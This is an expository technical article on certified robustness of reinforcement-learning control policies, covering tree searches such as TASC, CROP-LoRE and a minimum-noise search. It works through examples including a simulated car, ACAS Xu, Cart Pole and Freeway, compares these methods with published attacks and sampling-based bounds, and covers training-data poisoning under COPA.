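Suppose TASC certifies ε_k and then finds an unsafe state at the next bound on the schedule, ε_{k+1}. Every action on the path to that state comes from one of the verifier's sets. Because the verifier is complete, some perturbation of at most ε_{k+1} really causes each of these actions. An attacker can apply these perturbations one after another. The known start and the deterministic environment ensure that the car passes through the same states as in the simulation, so each perturbation meets the observation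 it was designed for. The car then enters the unsafe set, which proves that ε* is at most ε_{k+1}. Together with soundness, this gives

ε_k ≤ ε* ≤ ε_{k+1}

The certified bound is therefore below the true limit by at most one step of the schedule. In the example, the three numbers are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so the certified bound is a full step below it.

With an incomplete verifier, the gap can be larger. Suppose the bounds on the action values are loose in state K, and the verifier lists "keep speed" as possible there from 0.03 instead of 0.04. TASC then reaches KK at 0.03 and returns 0.02. A similar mistake in state BB would not change the result. Even if the verifier listed "keep speed" there from 0.01, the search would visit only one extra state, BBK, which is safe. The verifier's accuracy matters most at states where one wrong action leads towards a crash.

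This second result generally does not apply to policies that first estimate the state from an image, because the box around the predicted states can make the verifier list impossible actions. When the search stops at an unsafe state, the crash may be real or a false alarm.

If the box comes from median smoothing, soundness also holds only with some probability. For a tree of 500 nodes, if each node has a 0.01% chance of error, the chance of any error at a given ε is at most 5%.

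### Choosing the schedule and stopping early

The earlier search in *CROP*, by Wu and colleagues, jumps from one critical value of ε to the next, whereas TASC tries the values on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything changes there. A practical advantage of the fixed schedule is that the verifier only has to determine which actions are possible at a given ε, which tools such as α,β-CROWN can do directly. It never has to find the exact value at which an action becomes possible.

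The drawback is that someone has to choose the step size. With steps of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the search in the example would certify 0.039 instead of 0.03, but it would need 137 verifier calls instead of 11 if it rechecked every expanded state at each bound. Neither proof requires equal steps, so one could start with large steps and try intermediate values after the first failure. After the crash at 0.04, testing 0.035, 0.0375 and 0.03875 would raise the certified bound to 0.03875 with 15 more calls.

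Wu and colleagues also allow the search to stop at a time limit and return the last bound it finished checking. That bound is certified because the search has visited its whole tree. The search can't yet certify the bound in progress, even if every state so far was safe, because an unvisited branch might contain a crash. In the example, if time ran out just after TASC had simulated state K at ε = 0.03, it would return 0.02, although 0.03 is safe.

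If the search runs out of time, the certified bound is no longer guaranteed to be within one step of the true limit. That guarantee depends on finding an unsafe state at the next bound, and a search that timed out hasn't found one. The true limit may be much higher than the certified bound, so readers need to know whether the search ended because it found an unsafe state or because it ran out of time.

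Starting with small bounds also helps when time is limited, because their trees are small and the search usually has some result early. A binary search over ε would start in the middle of the range, and if the tree there were too large to finish, the program could use up all its time without certifying any attack.

### The highway experiments

Wu and colleagues tested TASC in three simulated highway driving scenarios. The policy receives images of the road, which the attacker perturbs. The researchers describe the task as a deterministic partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions have fixed outcomes and the policy does not receive the true state. The other vehicles are part of the environment, so they must also behave identically whenever the search repeats a sequence of actions.

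Safety in these scenarios means avoiding collisions, and the search checks for them using the simulator's true state. The policy is trained to maximize reward while meeting this safety requirement.

The policies have the two-part design described earlier, a perception network followed by a policy network. Wu and colleagues call this partially supervised reinforcement learning, or PSRL. It assumes that the true state is available during training, so the perception network can learn by comparing its predictions with the correct values. This assumption is realistic in a simulator, which stores the position of every car. After training, the policy receives only images.

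They present their method as the first to certify the safety of PSRL policies under such attacks. However, the tree search doesn't depend on the PSRL design. It would work the same way for a single network that maps images directly to actions, provided a sound verifier could compute the possible-action sets.

Wu and colleagues posted their preprint on 28 December 2022 and did not revise it. They published the paper in May 2024 at a workshop of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The only difference between the abstracts is that Wu and colleagues "propose" the PSRL framework in the preprint and "leverage" it in the workshop version, which no longer presents the framework itself as new.

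The experiments used horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. For the same policy and starting state, a certificate for 15 steps also covers the first 5 and the first 10, so the true limit cannot rise as the horizon grows. In the three-step example, a horizon of one step is too short to keep speed twice, so every ε is safe. The limit is 0.04 at two steps and stays the same at three, because the additional way to crash requires a larger perturbation.

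Wu and colleagues also limited the search to 500 nodes. Whether this cap matters depends on how many actions the attacker can cause at each step. With two actions, the full tree has 63 nodes at a horizon of 5, so the search can always finish, but it has 2,047 nodes at a horizon of 10 and 65,535 at 15. With five actions, even the five-step tree has 3,906 nodes. Still, 500 nodes are enough for at least 33 complete 15-step sequences, and for more if the sequences share their first few actions. If attacks rarely change a policy's action, the search can therefore certify the policy over 15 steps without coming near the cap.

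The cap complicates comparisons between policies, such as those Wu and colleagues made for several training methods. Two policies may have the same low certified bound, one because a small perturbation leads to a crash and the other because an attacker can make it switch between many harmless actions, such as changing lanes on an empty road a little earlier or later, until the tree exceeds 500 nodes. Continuing the search might show that the second policy is much safer.

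## Searching for the smallest perturbation that causes a violation

TASC tests perturbation bounds from a list chosen in advance. One can instead compute the smallest perturbation that could cause a crash. *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems* (Krish, Mata and colleagues, 2024) presents a tree search that returns the size of this perturbation and the attack itself. The paper calls the perturbation "noise" because it may come from an inaccurate sensor as well as from an attacker.

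### Following the cheapest action first

The search uses each action's threshold, the least noise that makes the policy take it in a given state, which nnenum finds by binary search. The action that the policy takes without noise has a threshold of zero. As before, a path through the tree costs as much as the largest threshold along it. The search works like this:

1. Compute the threshold of every action in the starting state and put the actions on a waiting list, with their thresholds as costs.
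2. Take the cheapest action off the list and simulate it. If the new state is unsafe, stop and return the path to it and the cost of that path.
3. If the new state is safe and the horizon is not yet reached, compute the thresholds there and add those actions to the list. Each one costs either its own threshold or the cost of the path so far, whichever is larger.
4. Go back to step 2.

This is a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route on a map. Here, a route's length is the length of its longest leg instead of the sum of its legs.

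In the three-step example from the previous section, the car crashes if it keeps its speed (K) twice in a row instead of braking (B). The search runs as follows:

| States simulated | Cost | Cheapest action still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| B, BB, BBB | 0 | K at the start, 0.03 |
| K, KB, KBB | 0.03 | K in state K, 0.04 |
| KK | 0.04 | none needed: crash, so return 0.04 and the path KK |

TASC visits the same states but certifies only 0.03, because its schedule rises in steps of 0.01. The minimum-noise search returns the true limit of 0.04.

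The pseudocode in the paper differs slightly from these steps. It ranks each action by its own threshold and, read literally, returns the threshold of the last action on the path. This ranking still leads to a violation that needs the smallest possible perturbation, but the returned threshold may be too low. On the path BKK, for example, the last action needs only 0.01, while the whole path needs 0.05. The correct answer is the largest threshold on the path, which is also how Krish and colleagues define the noise of a trajectory.

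### Why no cheaper violation exists

Krish and colleagues prove by contradiction that the first violation the search finds has the lowest cost. They assume that the search returns an unsafe path of cost c even though another unsafe path has a lower cost, c′.

- Consider the moment when the search took the action that raised the cost of the returned path to c.
- The search had not yet followed the cheaper path to its end, or it would have stopped there. The next action on that path was therefore on the waiting list.
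- That action cost at most c′, which is less than c. Since the search always takes the cheapest action, it would have taken this one instead.

So there can be no cheaper unsafe path.

This argument assumes exact thresholds, but in the experiments the binary search located each one only to within 0.01% of the sensor's range. If the tree search uses the upper end of each interval, its answer may exceed the true minimum by up to 0.01% of the range. These errors don't add up along a path, so subtracting this tolerance from the answer once gives a valid certificate.

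The search also needs a limit on the number of steps. A well-trained policy may never crash without noise, and because the search always extends the sequence that needs the least noise, it would follow the undisturbed steps forever and never try any noise. With a limit of 15 steps, the answer is exact for that period. A longer attack might succeed with less noise, so for longer periods the answer is only an upper bound on the smallest noise that causes a violation. If no sequence of actions leads to a violation within the step limit, the waiting list eventually runs empty, which proves that the policy is safe against noise of any size for that many steps.

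The search still gives a certificate if it stops early. Every unexplored path goes through some action on the waiting list, so it needs a perturbation at least as large as the smallest one needed for any action there. If time runs out in the example just after the search simulates BBB, the smallest perturbation needed for a waiting action is 0.03, so every bound below 0.03 is safe. Unlike TASC, the search doesn't have to finish a round of checks first.

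### Compared with a fixed schedule

Both algorithms have to explore every state that an attacker could cause with less noise than the limit, so the tree grows in the same way for both. But the minimum-noise search requires more work from the verifier, which must find a threshold for every action in every state the search expands.

In the example, the search needs five nonzero thresholds. A binary search over the range from 0 to 1 with a tolerance of 0.0001 takes 14 calls, so the five take 70. TASC with steps of 0.0001 would need 1,397 calls to certify 0.0399, but only about 50 if it started with steps of 0.01 and tried intermediate values after the crash. Some of the 70 calls are also wasted on finding, to four decimal places, the threshold of 0.08 at which the car keeps its speed in state BB, which is irrelevant because of the crash at 0.04.

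TASC's calls can also take less computation, because Wu and colleagues can work with loose bounds, even for networks that process images. Krish and colleagues need exact answers to prove that they have found the minimum. Their policies take a few numbers as input, such as distances and angles, not images.

In return, they get a concrete attack. Feeding the solver's false readings to the policy in the simulator reproduces the crash, whereas a crash that TASC finds may be a false alarm.

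Krish and colleagues' new contribution is finding the exact minimum perturbation that causes a violation, together with the attack that achieves it. They describe their approach as the first to provide certified guarantees, but Wu and colleagues had posted TASC, which already certified safety under bounded attacks, six months before Krish and colleagues submitted their paper.

### Searching backwards from a collision

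The search can also start from a collision and work back to a safe starting state. For each action, the program runs the environment one step in reverse to find the state from which that action leads to the collision. It then computes how much noise would make the policy choose that action there. The search keeps extending the path that needs the least noise until it reaches a safe starting state. In their aircraft example, Krish and colleagues count a state as a safe start if the system, starting from it, advises twice in a row that no turn is necessary.

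A forward search covers every collision an attacker could cause from one starting state, while a backward search covers every starting state from which an attacker could cause one particular collision. Searching backwards is therefore attractive when there are many possible starts and few collisions. For example, two aircraft can begin an encounter anywhere up to 60,000 feet apart, but they are within 500 feet of each other when they collide. A backward search also needs no step limit, because with enough noise some path leads back to a safe start. However, certifying the whole system would require searching backwards from every possible collision.

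The method works only if the program can compute the state before an action from the state after it. This is easy for an aircraft that turns at a constant rate, because the program can compute the turn in reverse. It is harder for the invented car from the first section, which loses 5 metres per second when it brakes. If the car is stationary after braking, it may have had any speed from 0 to 5 metres per second one second earlier. A search that followed only one of these speeds could miss an attack that passes through another.

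Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backward for collisions that happen without any noise. The prototype replaces the collision-avoidance system's large table of advice with 45 small neural networks. They traced whole sets of states rather than single states. For a given turn command, multiplying by a matrix moves a set forward by one second, so they moved it back by multiplying by the inverse matrix. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, so they could find which earlier states produce a given command by running the networks on a finite number of grid points.

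They divided all near-collisions into about 1.27 million sets, and usually needed less than a minute to find one that led back to a valid start. When they replayed such cases without rounding, the aircraft still collided, even though the sensors were perfect and the intruder flew in a straight line. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

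Random testing can easily miss such cases. For encounters that begin at different altitudes, Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random starts. In every resulting collision, the protected aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less. The backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. When the researchers restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search proved in about 32 minutes that no collision was possible. That proof covers the system with rounded inputs, not the original networks.

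Researchers have studied backward analysis less for controllers whose output varies continuously, such as a steering angle. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that backward analysis of these controllers requires tracing sets of outputs back through the neural network, which is difficult. A search over a short list of actions can avoid this by choosing an action, reversing the physics and then running the verifier forwards through the network to check whether the policy could have taken that action. For continuous controllers, Akinwande and colleagues deliberately overestimate the set of earlier states that could lead to the collision. If that set contains no permitted starting state, no permitted start can lead to the collision. They combine this with forward analysis, and their backward algorithms considerably outperform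 earlier ones on their benchmarks.

### Results on four systems

Krish and colleagues tested their search on four tasks. They scaled each sensor by its range, so 1% noise means that each reading may be off by up to 1% of its sensor's range.

| System | Task | Number of actions | Direction of search | Least noise found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | avoid another aircraft | 5 | backward | 0.6% |
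| Dubins Rejoin | fly in formation with a lead aircraft | 16 | forward | 7.2% |
| Cart Pole | balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | forward | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | land a spacecraft on a pad | 4 | forward | 0.1% |

For ACAS Xu, a 0.6% perturbation is an error of 385 feet in the distance to the other aircraft and about 2.3 degrees in each angle. For Dubins Rejoin, 7.2% is about 72 feet, in a task where coming within 150 feet of the lead aircraft counts as a collision. For Cart Pole, 1.6% is about 0.8 degrees in the angle of the pole. Only the ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander failures were caused by noise of less than 1%, although Krish and colleagues summarise their results that way.

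Each number in the table is the lowest result from searches that began in different states. Each search is exact for its starting state to within the tolerance, but a state outside the sample might need less noise to cause a violation. The researchers left out starting states from which the policy fails even without noise, and Lunar Lander had many of these. The step limit was 15 for Cart Pole. For Lunar Lander, the paper gives 15 in one place and 30 in another, so it is unclear how many steps that result covers.

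The ACAS Xu result also depends on the speeds of the two aircraft, which were fixed. None of the collisions in the sample began with one aircraft chasing the other, and Krish and colleagues conclude that such starts are safe with less than 1% noise. But Bak and Tran saw the system turn an aircraft back into danger during such a chase, without any noise. Their aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, so a threshold found for one pair of speeds is weak evidence about another pair.

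On ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, most of the smallest-perturbation attacks needed noise at more than 75% of the steps. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, most needed it at fewer than half. None of these attacks succeeded with noise at a single step. The search minimises the size of the largest error, not the number of errors, so a single, much larger error might also cause a crash.

On ACAS Xu and Cart Pole, the largest error tended to come near the end of the attack. This fits the expectation that a policy is hardest to mislead just before a collision, when the right action should be obvious. But on Dubins Rejoin and Lunar Lander, the largest error often came at the start. The attacks also revealed a bias in the Cart Pole policy. The smallest ones tended to push the cart to the right, which suggests that less noise is needed to cause a wrong push in that direction.

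To find the weakest sensor, Krish and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu search while allowing noise in only some of the three readings: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it and the direction it is heading.

| Readings with noise | Least noise found |
|---|---|
| all three | 0.63% |
| direction and heading | 0.85% |
| distance and direction | 1.30% |
| direction only | 1.38% |
| distance and heading | 2.14% |
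| heading only | 2.25% |
| distance only | more than 10% |

The direction to the intruder is the most vulnerable reading, since an error of about 5 degrees is enough to cause a collision. If engineers could protect only one sensor, they should choose the one that measures this direction, because protecting it would raise the smallest perturbation that causes a violation from 0.63% to 2.14%. Protecting the distance sensor would raise it only to 0.85%.

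### How close published attacks came to the minimum

Once the smallest perturbation is known, we can measure how much an ordinary attack overestimates it. Krish and colleagues ran three published attacks on Cart Pole, in 50 trials for which their search had found a violation with a 1.6% perturbation. The Strategic Attack, from 2017, adds noise only when the policy strongly prefers one action to the others. The Critical Point Attack, from 2020, predicts which few consecutive steps would be the most damaging to attack. The third is the attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in 2021.

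| Method | Least noise with any success | Least noise with success in all 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-noise search | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Trained attacker | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

The Strategic Attack failed in all 50 trials with noise of up to 14%, so someone who tried only that attack might have concluded that the policy tolerates almost nine times as much noise as it really does. The trained attacker gives a far better estimate, but at noise levels between 1.65% and 2.5%, it still failed in some trials even though a successful attack existed in every trial.

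Comparing the methods by noise is somewhat unfair to the two older ones, which were designed to disturb as few steps as possible. Even so, their successful attacks disturbed about eight steps, while the minimum-noise search found some that disturbed only six. The trained attacker disturbed all 15.

Without the certified minimum, a tester could not have known that 1.65% was close to the limit and 13.2% was not. A tester with only the two older attacks would even have seen them roughly agree. Cart Pole is a small problem, with two actions and four sensor readings, and an exact search may take too long for larger policies. An unfinished search can still be combined with an attack to bound the limit. For example, if the search on Cart Pole had stopped after certifying 1.2%, the trained attacker's success at 1.65% would have shown that the limit lay between those two numbers.

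## Tree search that certifies total reward, and when it says something about safety

The first published search of this kind, CROP-LoRE, certified total reward rather than safety. Fan Wu and colleagues presented it in *CROP* in 2021. For a given starting state and horizon, it computes a lower bound on the policy's total reward, or return, under any attack of size ε.

### From one critical value to the next

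CROP-LoRE analyses a smoothed policy. The radii described earlier give, for each action, a value of ε below which no attack can cause it. The search uses them as follows:

1. Run the policy without an attack. Its return is the bound for ε = 0. Put every action that the policy did not take on a priority queue, a waiting list sorted by radius.
2. Take the action with the smallest radius off the queue and raise ε to that radius.
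3. Simulate this action and everything that can follow it at the new ε, up to the horizon. Put the actions that are still impossible on the queue.
4. When no possible trajectory is left to explore, record the lowest return found so far as the bound for this ε, and go back to step 2.

The search ends when the queue is empty or ε reaches a preset limit. No new action becomes possible between two neighbouring values of ε, so each recorded return holds until the next value. Krish and colleagues later used the same kind of queue, but their search stops at the first violation. CROP-LoRE continues because a larger ε may lower the return further.

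If rewards are never negative, the search can skip many branches. Suppose the car in the three-step example earns 3 points each time it keeps its speed and 1 each time it brakes. Without an attack, it brakes three times and earns 3 points in total. At ε = 0.03, an attacker can make it keep its speed at the first step, which already earns 3 points. Later rewards can't bring the total below 3, so the search drops the whole branch. It never has to revisit that branch, because the lowest return found can only fall as ε grows.

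Wu and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks could make this pruning more effective. If an attack has reduced the return to 2, the search can drop every branch that has earned 2 points, provided the attack's perturbation is no larger than ε.

Pruning required Wu and colleagues to change one of their test games, Pong. An agent normally loses a point when it misses the ball, and they set this penalty to zero. (The paper names Freeway here, but Freeway has no ball.) The certified return then counts only the points the agent wins.

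### Results on Freeway and Pong

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Wu and colleagues certified agents over 200 steps and compared the bounds with the returns under projected gradient descent, a standard attack that improves a perturbation in small steps. The best agents came from two training methods: RadialRL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, and SA-MDP, by Zhang and colleagues. These are some of the certified returns:

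| Agent | ε | Smoothing noise σ | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| SA-MDP | 0.001 | much larger | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

An attacker who spreads a perturbation with Euclidean norm 1.2 evenly over an 84-by-84 image can change each pixel by about 1.4% of the brightness range. Certifying a return against such attacks requires a lot of smoothing noise, but in the table, too much noise lowers the bound again.

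Over a wide range of ε, the certified return equalled the return under attack. The certified return is a lower bound on the true worst case and the return under attack is an upper bound, so where they are equal, both are exact. Elsewhere there was a gap, and some agents did equally well under attack but had very different certified returns. The attack results alone can't show whether the weaker certificates reflect a real weakness or loose radii. In a highway driving simulator, Wu and colleagues found clear gaps for two training methods when they used a lot of noise. They say that a better attack might lower the observed return, or a better analysis might raise the bound.

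In Pong, the search certified a return above zero only with little smoothing noise and for a narrow range of small perturbations. Wu and colleagues conclude that Freeway is the more stable game. Their other results suggest some more specific reasons:

- Pong agents tolerate much less smoothing noise than some Freeway agents, and the radii are proportional to σ. For the same smoothed values, the radii at σ = 0.03 are about 33 times smaller than at σ = 1.0.
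- Points are rare. In a game that the paper illustrates, the agent had won two points after 320 steps, so an attacker would have to prevent at most two points in 200 steps to bring the return to zero.
- The radii are smallest when the agent's moves hardly matter, such as just after the ball has left the screen, but the search still has to follow each alternative.

### When a certified return proves safety

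If the certified minimum return is higher than the return of every unsafe trajectory, the attacked policy is safe, because following an unsafe trajectory would give it a return below that minimum. If every safe trajectory also has a higher return than every unsafe one, the search certifies safety whenever its tree contains no crash.

The simplest reward with this property is −1 for entering the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. A certified return of 0 then means that no attack within the bound causes a violation. Rewards that also depend on speed or comfort may not have this property. Suppose the car in the three-step example earns points as before, and a crash ends the drive and costs 2 points. The table compares this reward with two others:

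| ε at which the sequence becomes possible | Sequence | Return if a crash costs 2 points | Return if a crash costs 5 points | Return with −1 for a crash, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | brake, brake, brake | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.03 | keep, brake, brake | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.04 | keep, keep (crash) | 4 | 1 | −1 |

If a crash costs 2 points, the lowest return at ε = 0.04 is still 3, the same as without an attack. The bound is correct, but it doesn't show that an attacker can now make the car crash. The crash earns more than the safe, slow drive because the car gains 6 points for speed before losing 2.

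In this example, the crash penalty must be more than 4 points for every safe trajectory to score higher than every unsafe one. The highest-scoring unsafe trajectory brakes once and then keeps its speed twice, which earns 7 points before the penalty, while the lowest-scoring safe trajectory earns 3. With a longer horizon, a car can collect more points before it crashes, so the penalty would have to be larger.

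*CROP* includes experiments with both kinds of reward. In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole is upright, so a certified return of 10 over ten steps proves that the pole stayed up. In the highway simulator, the reward depends on speed, driving in the rightmost lane and avoiding crashes. A high certified return there does not rule out a crash unless one also shows that every drive with a crash earns less than that return.

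Pruning creates a further problem if a crash carries no penalty. All rewards in the example are then non-negative, and the search drops the branch as soon as the car has earned 3 points by keeping its speed, so it never simulates the crash that could follow one step later.

CROP-LoRE can still certify safety. The policy is already trained, so the reward used for certification doesn't have to be the one used for training. With the −1 reward and exact thresholds in place of radii, CROP-LoRE's bound in the example would fall from 0 to −1 at ε = 0.04, which is the true limit.

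In the TASC paper, Wu and colleagues certify only safety because they expect attacks to be very rare. A policy has to perform well in ordinary conditions or nobody would deploy it, but during a rare attack it matters far more that the car doesn't crash than that it arrives on time.

This argument is weaker if attacks are frequent. Someone who can make every car on a road stop for imaginary obstacles does great damage without causing a collision. A bound on a reward that includes progress would reveal this damage, but a safety certificate would not. A single reward measure is also better for tasks with no natural unsafe set. For example, a trading program can lose any amount of money, and any line between safe and unsafe losses would be somewhat arbitrary.

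A tree search can certify both safety and total reward, because it simulates every state an attacker could cause and can check each one for a crash while adding up the rewards. In the example, it could certify at ε = 0.03 both that the car doesn't crash and that it earns at least 3 points. The only change is that it couldn't prune branches by reward, because a pruned branch might contain a crash.

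### Bounds from averaging whole runs

Other methods certify reward without a tree. They run the policy many times with random noise in its observations and calculate how far an attack could shift the distribution of returns. *CROP*, by Wu and colleagues, presents one such method, CROP-GRE, which bounds both the average return and a chosen percentile, such as the median.

Let H be the number of steps and let the returns lie between J_min and J_max. If the attacker may use ε at every step, the combined Euclidean size of the perturbations is at most ε√H. The average return then falls by at most

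(J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H / σ

For the p-th percentile under attack, the return at a lower percentile p′ of the noisy runs without an attack is a valid lower bound:

p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ )

Take 400 steps, σ = 0.1 and returns between 0 and 10:

| ε | Percentile of noisy returns that bounds the median under attack | Largest possible fall in the average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 42nd | 1.6 |
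| 0.01 | 2.3rd | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.003rd | 32 |

At ε = 0.01 the bound on the average is useless, because the 16-point fall it allows is larger than the whole range. The median bound may still be informative. At ε = 0.02 the median bound fails too, because the expected number of runs below the required percentile is only one third in a sample of 10,000.

With CROP-GRE, the number of runs doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon, and the simulator never has to return to an earlier state. Most of its 500-step experiments finished within three hours. The deployed policy also needs only one noisy copy of each observation, whereas the policy that CROP-LoRE certifies averages over thousands.

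The result is weaker, however, because a bound on the median allows any outcome, including a crash, in almost half of all runs. CROP-GRE also assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbations in advance instead of adapting them to the agent's behaviour.

Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, covers adaptive attackers with a single budget B for the whole run. If the return exceeds a threshold with probability p without an attack, it does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) under attack. When the return is 1 for a safe drive and 0 for a crash, this bounds the probability of a safe drive. For example, if 99% of noisy drives are safe without an attack, at least 91% are safe under an attack with B = σ, and at least 63% with B = 2σ. A tree search can instead prove that there are no crashes, apart from any sampling error in its radii.

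*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) bounds the average return by finding the worst distribution of runs within a certain distance of the sampled one, a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 runs to find good settings and 10,000 more to compute a bound with 99% confidence. For Euclidean perturbations, their bounds were higher than those of policy smoothing, especially in Freeway with large budgets, but the difference shrank as they added more smoothing noise. The calculation took 0.016 seconds per budget on Cart Pole, against 0.039 for policy smoothing, though these times almost certainly exclude simulating the runs. They describe *CROP* as limited to attackers who don't adapt, which is true of CROP-GRE but not of CROP-LoRE, whose tree contains every sequence an adaptive attacker could cause.

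An average can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, extends the *ReCePS* approach to a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

U = (1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β < 0

Suppose one policy always earns 10 points, and another earns 11 in 95% of runs and −9 in the rest. Both average 10. With β = −0.2, the first still has a value of 10, but the second has a value of only about 4.5. But a certified value of 4.5 does not prove safety, because it could belong to the second policy or to one that always earns 4.5.

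The method solves a convex problem over sampled runs rather than searching a tree, and its derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. The paper justifies this assumption by noting that the first error affects everything that follows. For Euclidean budgets, Kumar and colleagues give the assumption firmer support by showing that any adaptive attack can be reduced to one that uses its whole budget at the start.

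The experiments covered Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and a machine that wears out and needs repair. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained for the average return, especially with large perturbation budgets, even when the bound was on the average return. The benefit had a limit on Lunar Lander, where the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8. The repair problem may explain this pattern. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to make it miss a necessary repair, but a policy that is too cautious wastes money on repairs.

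### Poisoned training data and cooperating agents

The same search works for other attacks if one can compute which actions the attacker could cause. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, apply it to an attacker who tampers with the training data and leaves the observations alone. The policy learns from recorded trajectories, of which the attacker may add or remove up to K. (Replacing one counts as two changes.)

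COPA divides the recordings into groups, trains a separate policy on each and lets these policies vote on every action. Each change affects only one group, so K changes can alter at most K votes. If 24 of 50 policies vote to brake and 20 to keep speed, changing three votes from braking to keeping speed reverses the result, 23 to 21. The search starts at K = 0, raises K to the next value that makes a new action possible, explores the new trajectories and records the lowest return.

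Unlike false readings, poisoned data can't change from one step to the next. The tree may therefore include sequences that could occur only if the attacker corrupted one set of policies at the first step and a different set at the second. These sequences can make the bound lower than necessary, but it remains valid.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on the games Freeway and Breakout and on highway driving. The Freeway policies tolerated the most poisoning, and using 50 groups gave higher bounds than using fewer. Counting votes from the last few steps as well as the current one helped in Freeway, where good actions tend to stay the same for a while, but not in Breakout or highway driving.

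Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for a lower bound on a team's reward. Each agent sees its own perturbed observation and takes the action it chooses most often under random noise. Where an attack could change that choice, the search also follows the agent's second most frequent action. A team has many more joint actions than a single agent has actions. For example, four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions. Requiring every agent to keep its action would be too strict, because one agent's mistake may not reduce the team's reward.

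Every agent needs a statistical test at every step, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. Mu and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of issued certificates that are wrong, and account for how much each agent matters to the team's reward. This certifies more agents than limiting the chance of any error would. It is a weaker basis for a safety proof, because a single wrong certificate can make the search miss the branch that leads to a crash.

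## How the horizon determines the amount of search

The amount of computation in a tree search, whether it certifies safety or total reward, depends mainly on how many nodes the program visits. For each node, the program runs a simulation step and, unless the node lies at the horizon, analyzes the policy. The number of nodes can grow exponentially with the horizon, at a rate that depends on how often an attacker can change the policy's action.

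### Counting the nodes

Suppose a policy chooses from A actions and an attacker could cause any of them in any state. The tree then has one node at the start, A nodes after one step, A² after two, and so on up to A^H after H steps. Call the total N. Multiplying the sum by A gives the same terms again, except that it adds A^(H+1) and loses the 1. So A·N − N = A^(H+1) − 1, and

N = (A^(H+1) − 1) / (A − 1)

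A search follows only the possible actions, so it usually visits far fewer nodes than the full tree contains. Its effective branching factor, b, is the number of branches per node in a regular tree with the same depth and number of nodes. This is roughly the average number of possible actions per node. The search therefore visits (b^(H+1) − 1)/(b − 1) nodes.

The invented car from the first section, which must stop before it reaches a parked vehicle, illustrates a typical value of b. An attacker who can falsify each reading by up to 11 metres can cause three action sequences over five steps. These sequences share some early steps and contain 13 nodes in total, compared with 63 in the full tree for two actions, so b is about 1.3.

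| Branches per node | Nodes at 5 steps | Nodes at 10 steps | Nodes at 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8 | 19 | 36 |
| 1.3 | 13 | 56 | 218 |
| 1.5 | 21 | 171 | 1,312 |
| 2 | 63 | 2,047 | 65,535 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 12.2 million | 38 billion |

If a policy has five actions and b is 1.3, the search visits 0.3% of the full tree at a horizon of 5 steps and about six billionths of it at 15. The fraction shrinks only because the full tree grows much faster than the search. The amount of search still increases 17-fold between those horizons and continues to double about every 2.6 steps.

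These horizons are measured in decisions, so a car that decides ten times per second needs 50 steps to cover five seconds. At b = 1.3, that search requires about 2.2 million nodes, compared with 13 for a car that decides once per second. Shorter steps are feasible only if they also reduce b.

The tree can also grow more slowly at later steps. After five steps, the invented car is stationary in all three sequences, and errors of up to 11 metres can't create more branches. Each further step adds only three nodes, so the tree has 28 nodes at ten steps and 43 at fifteen, and b falls to about 1.1. The tree keeps growing exponentially only if the attacker keeps getting new chances to change the action.

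### Why a tiny fraction can be a complete proof

The tree search leaves out an action sequence only if it contains an action that the verifier has proved no allowed perturbation can cause. By contrast, a tester who tried 218 random sequences out of billions and saw no crash would have learned little about the rest.

With five actions and 15 steps, a single proof of this kind that rules out one action at the first step removes 7.6 billion nodes, a fifth of the tree. If the verifier is unsound, one mistake could wrongly exclude just as many nodes from the search.

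### What TASC's fractions reveal

In the TASC paper, Wu and colleagues report that with a horizon of 5 steps, the search explored less than 5% of the tree in every case. It explored less than 0.01% at 10 steps and less than 0.001% at 15. Only a few runs reached the cap of 500 nodes.

The significance of these numbers depends on how many actions the car could choose from, which Wu and colleagues do not state. The most likely number is five. The Farama Foundation lists five standard commands for highway-env, an open-source driving simulator: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, go faster, go slower and do nothing. These are the default in the simulator's *Highway* scenario and in *Two Way*, where the car has to overtake slower vehicles. The highway experiments in *CROP* used the same five. However, Wu and colleagues customised their scenarios, so their car could have had more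 or fewer actions.

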